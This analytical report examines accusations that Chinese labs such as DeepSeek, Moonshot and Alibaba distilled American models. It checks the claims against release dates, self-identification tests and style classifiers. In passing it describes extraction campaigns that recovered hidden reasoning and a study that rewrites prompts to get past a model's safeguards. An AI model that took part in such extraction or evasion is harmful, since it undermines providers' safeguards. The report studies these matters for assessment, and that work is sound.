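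If the claim is true, an outside tester who sent benchmark questions to Moonshot's or DeepSeek's service could have received some of Claude's answers. The score would then overstate the Chinese model's capability, and part of the capability gap would be an illusion. Anthropic doesn't allege that this happened to any published benchmark result. But Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. For those eleven days, outsiders could test the model only through the company's service. Analysts should prefer scores from downloaded weights, because testers who run the model themselves can keep questions from reaching another model.

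### When access records reveal the training

Access records can sometimes provide evidence of training because laboratories also use Claude as a programming assistant. According to the September report, SenseTime bought logs of users' conversations with Claude, then used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such requests are much better evidence of training than the number of exchanges.

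Anthropic says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also says that Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude to produce training data. These claims are specific enough for Alibaba and Xiaomi to contest. Anthropic's report includes a few sample prompts, but not the logs or training code that would let an outsider confirm the claims.

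Whether the laboratories obtained reasoning traces matters as much as the number of exchanges. Anthropic says several laboratories recovered reasoning that it had tried to hide. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight independent researchers at seven institutions showed how customers could obtain hidden reasoning from proprietary models, and that their paper implicated Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they had reported to it, and the providers have since blocked the researchers' attacks.

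### The government's accusations

In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation but also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said the government had "information" about this and that Moonshot had built an internal platform to switch between methods of access. He didn't publish the information.

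On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation published the most detailed official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The six developers it accuses are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and it describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

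The advisory is broader, listing alleged teachers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with the skills each laboratory wanted. But it gives only rough totals for the data collected, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The agencies also don't explain how they concluded that a particular teacher contributed to a particular student. They may have had intelligence they couldn't publish or relied on the providers' access records. If they relied on those records, the advisory and Anthropic's reports are partly the same evidence, and an analyst shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

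The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have downloaded that model and trained on its outputs without deceiving anyone. The list also includes GPT-3, although the advisory dates Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025 and OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. The agencies may have used "GPT-3" loosely for a later model, in which case the other names on the list may be imprecise too.

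### Dates for R1 and V3

A model can't have learned from a teacher that didn't exist when the model's training ended. The simplest check on an accusation is therefore to compare the date the alleged teacher became available with the student's release date. The claim is false for that version of the student if the teacher came later, and unlikely if the teacher came only a few days earlier.

The advisory places DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the listed teacher models came out after the first versions of R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions. The next table shows the DeepSeek release that followed each of several alleged teachers.

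| Alleged teacher | Released | Next V3 or R1 release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 2 weeks |
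| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 9 weeks |

Much of the claim about V3 is still possible if it covers later versions. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 for V3.1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2. An experimental V3.2 came out the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only the finished version, released in December, could have benefited from that model.

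R1 can't have been trained on Grok 4, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek last updated it in May 2025, before any of them existed. By the advisory's own dates, the campaign ended in mid-2025, so it couldn't have used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September. The agencies may have combined a list of every model DeepSeek ever queried with the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. If so, the list is evidence that DeepSeek had access to those teachers, but not that it trained R1 on them.

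The list also omits o1, the teacher most people suspected in January 2025 and the only OpenAI model of the time with reasoning comparable to R1's. The only listed models available before R1 were GPT-4 variants such as GPT-4o, which is far worse than R1 at mathematics. GPT-4o could have graded answers or supplied examples of good writing, but it couldn't have provided the worked solutions that would explain R1's mathematics. The advisory therefore does little to support the theory that R1's capability gap came from a foreign teacher.

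The advisory makes a similar error about MiniMax. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax distilled to improve its M2 model. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the claim can only be true of a later update.

The test also applies to Anthropic's claims. The large number of exchanges it attributes to Alibaba took place from May to July 2026, so they couldn't have been used to train any version of Qwen released before May. If Alibaba trained an earlier version on Claude's outputs, it must have collected them before May, and Anthropic gives no figure for that period.

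### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

The accusation about Kimi K3 narrowly passes the date test. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, is dated 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a suspension order. Senators criticise this order and other government actions on access to advanced models in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The public had access to Fable only from 1 July, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it would have had 15 days to distil Fable, or 37 if it somehow had access from 9 June.

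That was far too short for Fable to influence K3's pretraining. Fine-tuning takes much less time. A dataset of one million traces with 10,000 tokens each contains 10 billion tokens, and training K3's 104 billion active parameters on them once would take

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 6 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 30 per cent of their top speed, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek said it used for V3 could do this in about three hours. Collecting a million exchanges in 15 days would have required about 67,000 a day, roughly a quarter of the average rate that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot that summer. A late round of training on Fable's outputs was therefore possible.

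But Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect as a teacher for K3. Two weeks leave little time for the data filtering and reinforcement learning he expects after the first fine-tuning. Moonshot could have added a small amount of Fable's text at the end to improve particular skills, but this would hardly explain K3's performance across many subjects.

Anthropic's own report suggests that the teacher was Claude Opus rather than Fable. It says that the vast majority of the requests forwarded in Moonshot's campaign went to Opus, and its account of that campaign doesn't mention Fable. The campaigns it describes since February targeted Opus-class models. The only laboratory it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's cyber skills and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked Kratsios for his statement in July, but two months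 later the company published no evidence for the statement's central claim.

The accusation that K3 learned from Opus is more plausible. Moonshot had been querying Claude since before February 2026, and some of its 23 million exchanges between May and July came before K3's launch. That would have left enough time for proper post-training. The agencies may be right that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable but wrong about how much K3 gained from it.

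### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of being at the centre of a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that volume rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

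These requests amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for May to July. Even at 25,000 tokens each, they would contain 400 million tokens, a tenth of the text that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The requests were only attempts, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many succeeded. It also isn't sure that all the operators belonged to a single group, and it doesn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

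The dates further weaken the connection to K3. The peak came more than a week after Moonshot launched the model and two or three days before it was due to publish the weights, so whatever the operators obtained on those days could only have helped a later model. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

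OpenAI's disclosure is still useful as a second report about Moonshot. Anthropic describes similar attempts by the laboratory to recover hidden reasoning in the same period. If the two companies identified Moonshot separately, each report makes the other more credible. But the companies share information about such threats, so one company's suspicion may have influenced the other's attribution.

### What Chinese researchers have published themselves

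The best evidence of training comes from Chinese documents. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In several of the papers, the researchers name both the teacher and student models, so readers don't have to rely on an American company's logs.

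In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. They built the examples by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents, then using those plans to help train a smaller model.

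These papers show that Chinese groups, including researchers at a company that Anthropic now accuses, trained on American outputs. But the projects were small or specialised, and the researchers disclosed them. The papers don't show that Alibaba's main Qwen models depended on a foreign teacher model, and they don't confirm the alleged collection of 151 million exchanges.

In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that encourages distillation for industrial uses, mainly to make AI cheaper to run in factories. None of the government documents contains an instruction for companies to distil American models. The documents are compatible with the American agencies' view that Beijing was aware of the practice, but they aren't evidence that Beijing directed it.

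Reuters also reported that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where the boundary lies between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection, according to one of Reuters's sources. This suggests that some of them work close to it.

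### Denials and counter-accusations

Chinese officials have rejected every accusation. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A day after the September advisory came out, the Ministry of Commerce said the document had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Moonshot denied in July creating K3 by distillation. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about the June and September accusations.

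China's Ministry of Commerce made its most substantial argument on 27 July, in reply to the charge about K3. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) points to the very short interval between the releases of Chinese and American models. This form of date test counts against the claim about Fable, but not against distillation from older models such as Opus. A laboratory that continuously collected outputs from each new American model would probably also release its own models soon after the American ones, so a short lag is weak evidence either way.

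The ministry also claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, though it names none. Some Americans have done this openly. The OpenThoughts researchers trained their best student models on the outputs of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Thinking Machines used another Qwen model as the teacher in its on-policy distillation experiments. Both teachers have open weights and permissive licences, so neither case involved the false accounts that Anthropic describes.

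The counter-accusation matters for estimating compute, whether or not the distillation was permitted. If the American reference model had been distilled from a Chinese model, it would make a Chinese model's capability gap look too small.

### Interests and independent checks

Anthropic has some incentive to exaggerate the alleged campaigns, because it also wants changes in policy. RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to restrict China's access to advanced computing and to clarify antitrust law so that American laboratories could share information about distillation. But the accusations could also hurt Anthropic with investors. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) notes that the dispute raises doubts about how well the company can defend its lead, just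 as it prepares to sell shares.

OpenAI competes with the laboratories it accuses. Its February memo to legislators also pointed to China's rapid expansion of electricity supply, a common argument for helping American AI companies build. The US government has used the accusations in trade disputes. Quartz (2026) reports that, the day before Kratsios accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on models built through intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials also have good reason to deny conduct that could bring sanctions.

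The accusations could be true, but the providers have an interest in making them, which makes outside confirmation more valuable. So far there is very little. No neutral party has published an examination of the providers' access records. The independent researchers confirmed a weakness that laboratories could have exploited, and Reuters confirmed that some groups trained on American outputs, but neither verified any exchange counts. A provider could let an auditor inspect a sample of its records without publishing customers' data or revealing how it detects extraction.

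### How far the evidence reaches

The next table grades the public evidence for each main case on the first three questions. It omits the fourth because no accuser has published evidence of how much a particular model gained from distillation.

| Case | Access | Collection at scale | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and OpenAI's models, 2024–25 | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, and DeepSeek denies part of it |
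| DeepSeek and Claude, to February 2026 | Detailed | Detailed, but small | Inferred from the requests |
| DeepSeek and Claude, July 2026 | Detailed | Detailed | Asserted |
| MiniMax and Claude | Detailed | Detailed | Inferred from requests and timing |
| Alibaba and Claude | Detailed | Detailed | Asserted, with versions named |
| Zhipu, Xiaomi and Claude | Detailed | Detailed | Asserted |
| Moonshot and Claude Opus | Detailed | Detailed | Asserted |
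| Moonshot and Claude Fable 5 | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, and doubtful on dates |
| Moonshot and OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Asserted | Detailed, but small | No evidence |
| Research groups in the Reuters review | Documented | Documented, but small | Documented |

Without measurements, people close to the dispute disagree about how much the training contributed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the American lead. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described distillation as one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

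Lambert expects the benefit of distillation to keep shrinking, whereas the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) expects the gains to compound, because a model that has learned from a teacher can solve more problems in reinforcement learning and so improves further. Its developer can then use the improved model to train a better base model. Both could be right about different laboratories, since the early advantage helps most when a developer's own model rarely solves such problems.

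Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation can considerably improve coding, reasoning and agentic skills with fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, the gain for skills missing from the teacher's outputs may be greater than the factor of about 1 that the 2023 imitation experiments suggest. But Anthropic gives no scores, model sizes or compute figures, so an analyst can't convert these findings into a compute-equivalent gain.

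The access records can still help in choosing a factor within the range of 1.5 to 5 that seems reasonable for a broad index. Detailed evidence that a laboratory collected millions of exchanges with reasoning traces, at least several months before it released its model, supports a factor near the upper end. A few thousand attempted extractions, or a teacher that appeared two weeks before the student, supports no increase. Even the best-supported accusation doesn't justify a factor of 10 or 20, because the records show how much text a laboratory obtained, while most of the uncertainty is about how much a strong model can still learn from that text.

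## Testing what a model says it is

An analyst who can't see a provider's access records can still test the model, most simply by asking its name. A model that calls itself Claude, although Anthropic didn't make it, may have learned from Claude's answers. But models also give false names for reasons unrelated to distillation, and developers can easily delete a teacher's name from their training data. Asking is therefore an easy way to find a possible teacher, but the answer is weak evidence that the developer used one, and it doesn't show how much the student gained.

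### DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT

The test became popular in the last week of December 2024, when users noticed that DeepSeek's new V3 model called itself ChatGPT. The researcher Lucas Beyer got that answer in five of eight attempts on 27 December, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, republished from TechCrunch, reports that V3 identified itself in TechCrunch's tests as the version of GPT-4 released in 2023. When asked about DeepSeek's API, it gave instructions for OpenAI's.

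Eight attempts are too few to measure a rate, since five out of eight is compatible with anything from about 25 to 90 per cent. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a later survey on the forum LessWrong, sent V3 56 requests with a wider mix of questions in English and Chinese, and found false names in 16 per cent of the replies.

### Who claims to be whom

Since then, several Chinese models have called themselves Claude. In an early case, *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude accounted for 32 per cent of the clearly false identities that Alibaba's Qwen-Max gave. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi" and gave a false name in 39 per cent of its replies. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash said that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet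 and that it had been released in April 2024. Anthropic released that model in June, so even a specific claim can be partly invented.

A larger LessWrong survey, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, covered 190 models. It found that when Kimi K2, its September 2025 update and K2.5 misnamed themselves, the wrong name was Claude about 95 to 100 per cent of the time.

Western models also misidentify themselves, sometimes as Chinese ones. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one question and named DeepSeek as its developer in reply to another. Nvidia's Nemotron models tend to claim to be Qwen or ChatGPT. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and that those naming DeepSeek included models from the American companies Arcee and Prime Intellect. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that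 Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be made by the Chinese company Baidu.

Anyone who treats it as proof of distillation when Kimi identifies itself as Claude has to explain why it isn't also proof when Claude identifies itself as a DeepSeek model. The best answer is that Kimi K2.5 often gives one false name in English, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives several, and only in Chinese.

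### Why models give false names

A language model answers a question about its identity as it answers any other, by producing words that are likely given its training and the text it receives with the question. It has no built-in record of its own name.

A model may give a false name because its developer fine-tuned it on a teacher model's answers. The student learns phrases that recur in those answers, which may include the teacher's name. Lambert gives this as the reason Chinese models say they are Claude, and adds that training data without the teacher's reasoning would probably not produce this behaviour. If he is right, a persistent false name is also a hint that the developer obtained reasoning traces, which would support a larger estimate of how much the student gained from distillation.

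Another source is the web, where people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations since 2022. Developers collect these along with other text for pretraining. DeepSeek says this happened with V3. Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, before any fine-tuning as an assistant, identified itself as GPT in many replies.

A model may also produce the most common name for an assistant. Soon after ChatGPT's release, almost any model trained as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. A commenter on the 102-model LessWrong survey reports that some models trained only on pre-2022 text and fine-tuned without a name claim to be Siri or Alexa. The most common name depends on the language. Chinese text about assistants often mentions DeepSeek and Qwen, which could explain Claude's mistakes.

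These causes have more effect when there is no system prompt. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a provider places before the user's first message, and it often states the model's name. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user complained that Claude Opus had given the wrong version. Someone replied that models often guess their version from their training data unless the system prompt names it.

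Of these causes, only training on a teacher's answers can involve deliberate distillation, and even then the developer may have downloaded a public dataset without checking which model wrote the answers, instead of querying the teacher. A student can also pick up a name indirectly. If it was trained on V3's answers, it might learn to call itself ChatGPT even though its developer never used an OpenAI model, and the analyst would then suspect the wrong teacher.

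### How to run the test

The analyst first has to establish which model is answering. If Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a reply of "I am Claude" from its service could have been true. Running downloaded weights avoids this problem. For a closed model, the analyst can compare its answers to other questions with those of known models. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that uses one-word answers, such as the name of a colour. The researchers checked 96 services, and 92 appeared to be running the model they advertised. One had substituted a different model.

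The next step is to send questions without a system prompt and check that the provider hasn't added one. *Who do LLMs self identify as* checked this by sending very short messages such as "hi" and counting the tokens the provider reported receiving. A count above about ten suggested hidden instructions. Even without hidden instructions, the choice of provider can affect which name a model gives. Claude Opus 4.8 gave false names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own API.

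The analyst should ask short, neutral questions many times in several languages. The 190-model survey used eight questions in eight languages and sampled each five times, for 320 answers per model. If the answers are independent, a model that gives a false name 1 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 320 answers, but only an 8 per cent chance in eight answers. False names were rarest in English and most common in Japanese. Qwen2.5 models often misnamed themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, so a test only in Chinese, the developer's own language, would have missed the problem.

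Leading questions such as "Are you Claude?" need a control, because some models agree with almost anything. The survey also included questions about three invented assistants. Agreement with a real name is informative only if it is much more frequent than agreement with the invented ones.

If the model shows its reasoning, the analyst should search that too. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a false name in 77 per cent of replies in the 102-model survey, and one of its reasoning traces included the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond". *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found such confusion to be rare in four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which confused their identity in only four of 320 trials.

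When the weights are open, comparing the base model with the fine-tuned version helps locate the source of a false name. If the base model says it is GPT and the fine-tuned version doesn't, the name probably came from pretraining text and fine-tuning suppressed it. If only the fine-tuned version says it is Claude, the fine-tuning data is the more likely source, and deliberate distillation becomes more plausible.

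Finally, the analyst should put the same questions to models whose history is known, some distilled from a known teacher and some not distilled at all. Undistilled models are hard to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that developers may already have distilled most leading models from each other. Its experiments mainly use models from different American organisations, where legal constraints limit distillation.

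### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Lee and colleagues treated false names as a measure of distillation. They tested eight models with a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's safeguards, starting from 50 questions about things like the model's developer and location. Another model judged the replies, and people who checked its judgments mostly agreed with them. DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus produced the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost none.

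V3 scored 0.25 on the measure that counted only claims to be another known model. It scored 0.07 on a stricter measure that excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so the prompts may have suggested some of the names. A model that resists such prompts well will score low whatever its history. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than V3, which suggests that ordinary pretraining text can produce a high score without anyone deliberately choosing a teacher model.

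Li, Zhuang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions and found that seven misidentified themselves, although other counts in their paper range from six to eight. They then compared how often each part of speech appeared in these models' output and in the output of the models they had identified themselves as. The patterns differed, so the researchers attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, rather than to copying.

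That comparison can show that a model isn't a rival's product under a new label, but it can't rule out fine-tuning on the rival's answers, because a model with its own pretraining may still write differently from the one that produced those answers. The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith. Their study is better evidence that models often misidentify themselves than that distillation isn't the cause.

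### An error-rate example

How much weight a false name deserves depends on how often models without a foreign teacher give one. The surveys don't measure this rate directly, because they include models whose history nobody outside the company knows, but they do limit its plausible range. In the 190-model survey, about 60 per cent of models gave a false name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers.

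Suppose an analyst tests 100 models, 20 of which learned from a foreign teacher, and 16 of those 20 give a false name at least once. To match the survey's rate of 60 per cent, 44 of the other 80 must also do so. A stricter rule might count only models that give false names in at least 16 per cent of replies, as five models did in the 102-model survey. Suppose the example also has five such models, and three of them had a foreign teacher.

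| Result | Foreign teacher | No foreign teacher | Share with a foreign teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false name | 16 | 44 | 27% |
| No false name | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| False names in at least 16% of replies | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| False names in fewer replies, or none | 17 | 78 | 18% |

If a model gives a false name for itself once, the probability that it had a foreign teacher rises only from 20 to 27 per cent. Frequent false names raise it to 60 per cent, but a rule that requires them misses 17 of the 20 distilled models. The split between models with and without a foreign teacher is an assumption, so the table illustrates the reasoning rather than the true error rates.

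Checking whether a model keeps giving the same name improves on both rules. One model in the larger survey, Perceptron Mk1, misnamed itself in 88 per cent of its answers but used more than a dozen names, and the most common accounted for less than half. It seems never to have learned a name. Kimi's nearly exclusive use of the name Claude is much better evidence of a particular source.

### Why a clean result proves little

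A developer can search its training data for "Claude" and "Anthropic", delete or replace the words, and add examples that give the student's correct name. This hardly affects what the student learns about mathematics or programming. Microsoft's Phi-4 may be an example. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet most of its replies named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer. They suspect that Microsoft deliberately curated the identity data.

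Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.208 as a base model and 0.001 after fine-tuning. Users also caught the Spark model, made by the Chinese company iFlytek, claiming to come from OpenAI, and iFlytek fixed the problem. When Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested Spark, it identified itself correctly every time.

More recent models show equally sharp changes between versions. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with indirect questions, such as which organisation a film detective would accuse of creating the model, followed by up to three further questions. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from zero to 82 per cent, the highest being for MiniMax-M2.5. The share fell from 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 per cent for K2.6, and from 74 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus. They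 suggest that the developers improved the models' training on their own identity, but call their results correlative.

The fall in Qwen's rate is especially informative because Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. If that is true, most of the false names disappeared while the distillation continued. Other models may have low rates simply because a provider's hidden system prompt supplied the right name. Krishna and Jain reached all their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The 102-model survey excluded Grok 4.1 because every provider found on OpenRouter added a hidden system prompt.

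A clean result could sometimes make distillation slightly more likely. Suppose that, in the earlier example, eight of the 16 developers whose distilled models gave a false name had removed it. Then 12 of the 48 models with clean results would have had a foreign teacher, or 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the test.

Developers can add names as easily as they can remove them. A state with hidden compute could train its model to say it was Claude, so that investigators would attribute the capability gap to distillation. An analyst who finds a model that gives another model's name should therefore look for evidence that is harder to fake or erase, such as the teacher's style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that AI models asked to identify the source of a text usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

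## Testing for stylistic and statistical fingerprints

A style test compares a model's writing with that of its possible teachers, and can find a likeness even after a developer has removed a teacher's name from the training data. But likeness alone is weak evidence of distillation, because models also write alike when they share web text, data suppliers or similar training methods. Tests that measure how a model changed between versions, or that check for a mark the teacher's provider planted in its replies, have worked much better in experiments. The published results on disputed models such as DeepSeek's R1 lack the controls needed to make them convincing.

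### How a style classifier works

To build a style classifier, researchers give the same prompts to several models, label each reply with the model that wrote it, train a program to predict the label, and test it on new replies. Sun, Yin and colleagues did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 replies from each model and set aside 1,000 of those for the test. The classifier named the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

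The simplest classifiers count words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare across the collection. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". More accurate classifiers use a text encoder, a language model that turns a whole passage into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. Sun and colleagues trained an encoder on altered versions of the replies to find out which features mattered.

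| Material the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full replies | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Word and phrase counts only (simple classifier) | 85.5% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is therefore enough to identify most replies, and a model's habits of layout are surprisingly distinctive.

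### Why a match doesn't identify a teacher

These results show that each model has its own style, but not where it got that style. The classifier assigns every text to a model on its list, even when the text came from a model that isn't on the list.

Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by adding Microsoft's Phi-4 to the five models, then leaving out one model at a time and matching each of its replies to one of the others. The classifier attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok-2's replies to GPT-4o. It also attributed 55.9 per cent of GPT-4o's replies to Phi-4, which came out seven months later, so it can't have been GPT-4o's teacher. The influence probably ran the other way, since Microsoft used a lot of synthetic data to train Phi-4. When the researchers left out DeepSeek-V3, the classifier attributed 76.0 per cent of its replies to Phi-4. The two models may resemble each other because both were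 trained on text from OpenAI's models.

Fine-tuning on another model's replies transfers style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They also fine-tuned two identical copies of a Qwen model, one on replies from Meta's Llama and the other on replies from Google's Gemma. A classifier could then distinguish the copies 98.9 per cent of the time.

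Students still don't become stylistic copies of their teachers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models in which the smaller had learned from the larger. Their classifier distinguished student from teacher in 74.6, 77.9 and 99.6 per cent of texts, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for pairs of ordinary Llama models. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning on a teacher's replies makes the two models harder to tell apart but doesn't remove every difference.

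A difference in style therefore doesn't rule out distillation, which is another reason to doubt Li, Zhuang and colleagues' conclusion that false names aren't due to copying.

### The Copyleaks result on R1

In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI-written text, announced that its classifier had attributed 74.2 per cent of R1's texts to OpenAI. Its researchers describe the method in *Detecting stylistic fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Bitton, Bitton and Nisan, 2025). They trained three classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and counted a match only when all three agreed. On new texts from these four families, they report a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent.

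That low rate measures how rarely the system confuses the four model families it was trained to recognize, not how often it matches an unfamiliar model to OpenAI when the developer never trained on OpenAI's outputs. To estimate the second rate, Copyleaks would have needed a set of models with known training histories, some trained on OpenAI's outputs and some not.

Copyleaks's system can report that a text matches none of the four families, which makes its 74 per cent result more striking than the forced choices in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But it seems to have missed a model that was probably distilled from one of those families. Copyleaks reported that over 99 per cent of Phi-4's texts matched none of them, although Lee and colleagues describe Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT.

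Copyleaks also has a commercial interest in showing that its software can settle a famous dispute. Even if we take the 74 per cent at face value, R1 could have picked up OpenAI's style innocently, from the chatbot answers in V3's pretraining text. The match is evidence that R1 learned from OpenAI's text, but it doesn't show whether that text was scraped from the web or came from answers that DeepSeek collected on purpose.

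### Overused phrases and R1's May 2025 update

Sam Paech, an independent developer who tests models' writing, collects creative writing from the models and lists the words and phrases that each uses far more often than human authors do. He then feeds the lists to software that biologists use to draw evolutionary trees. The software places models with similar lists on neighbouring branches.

The original R1 was close to OpenAI's models on Paech's tree, but the May 2025 update was close to Google's Gemini. Paech suggested on social media that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's.

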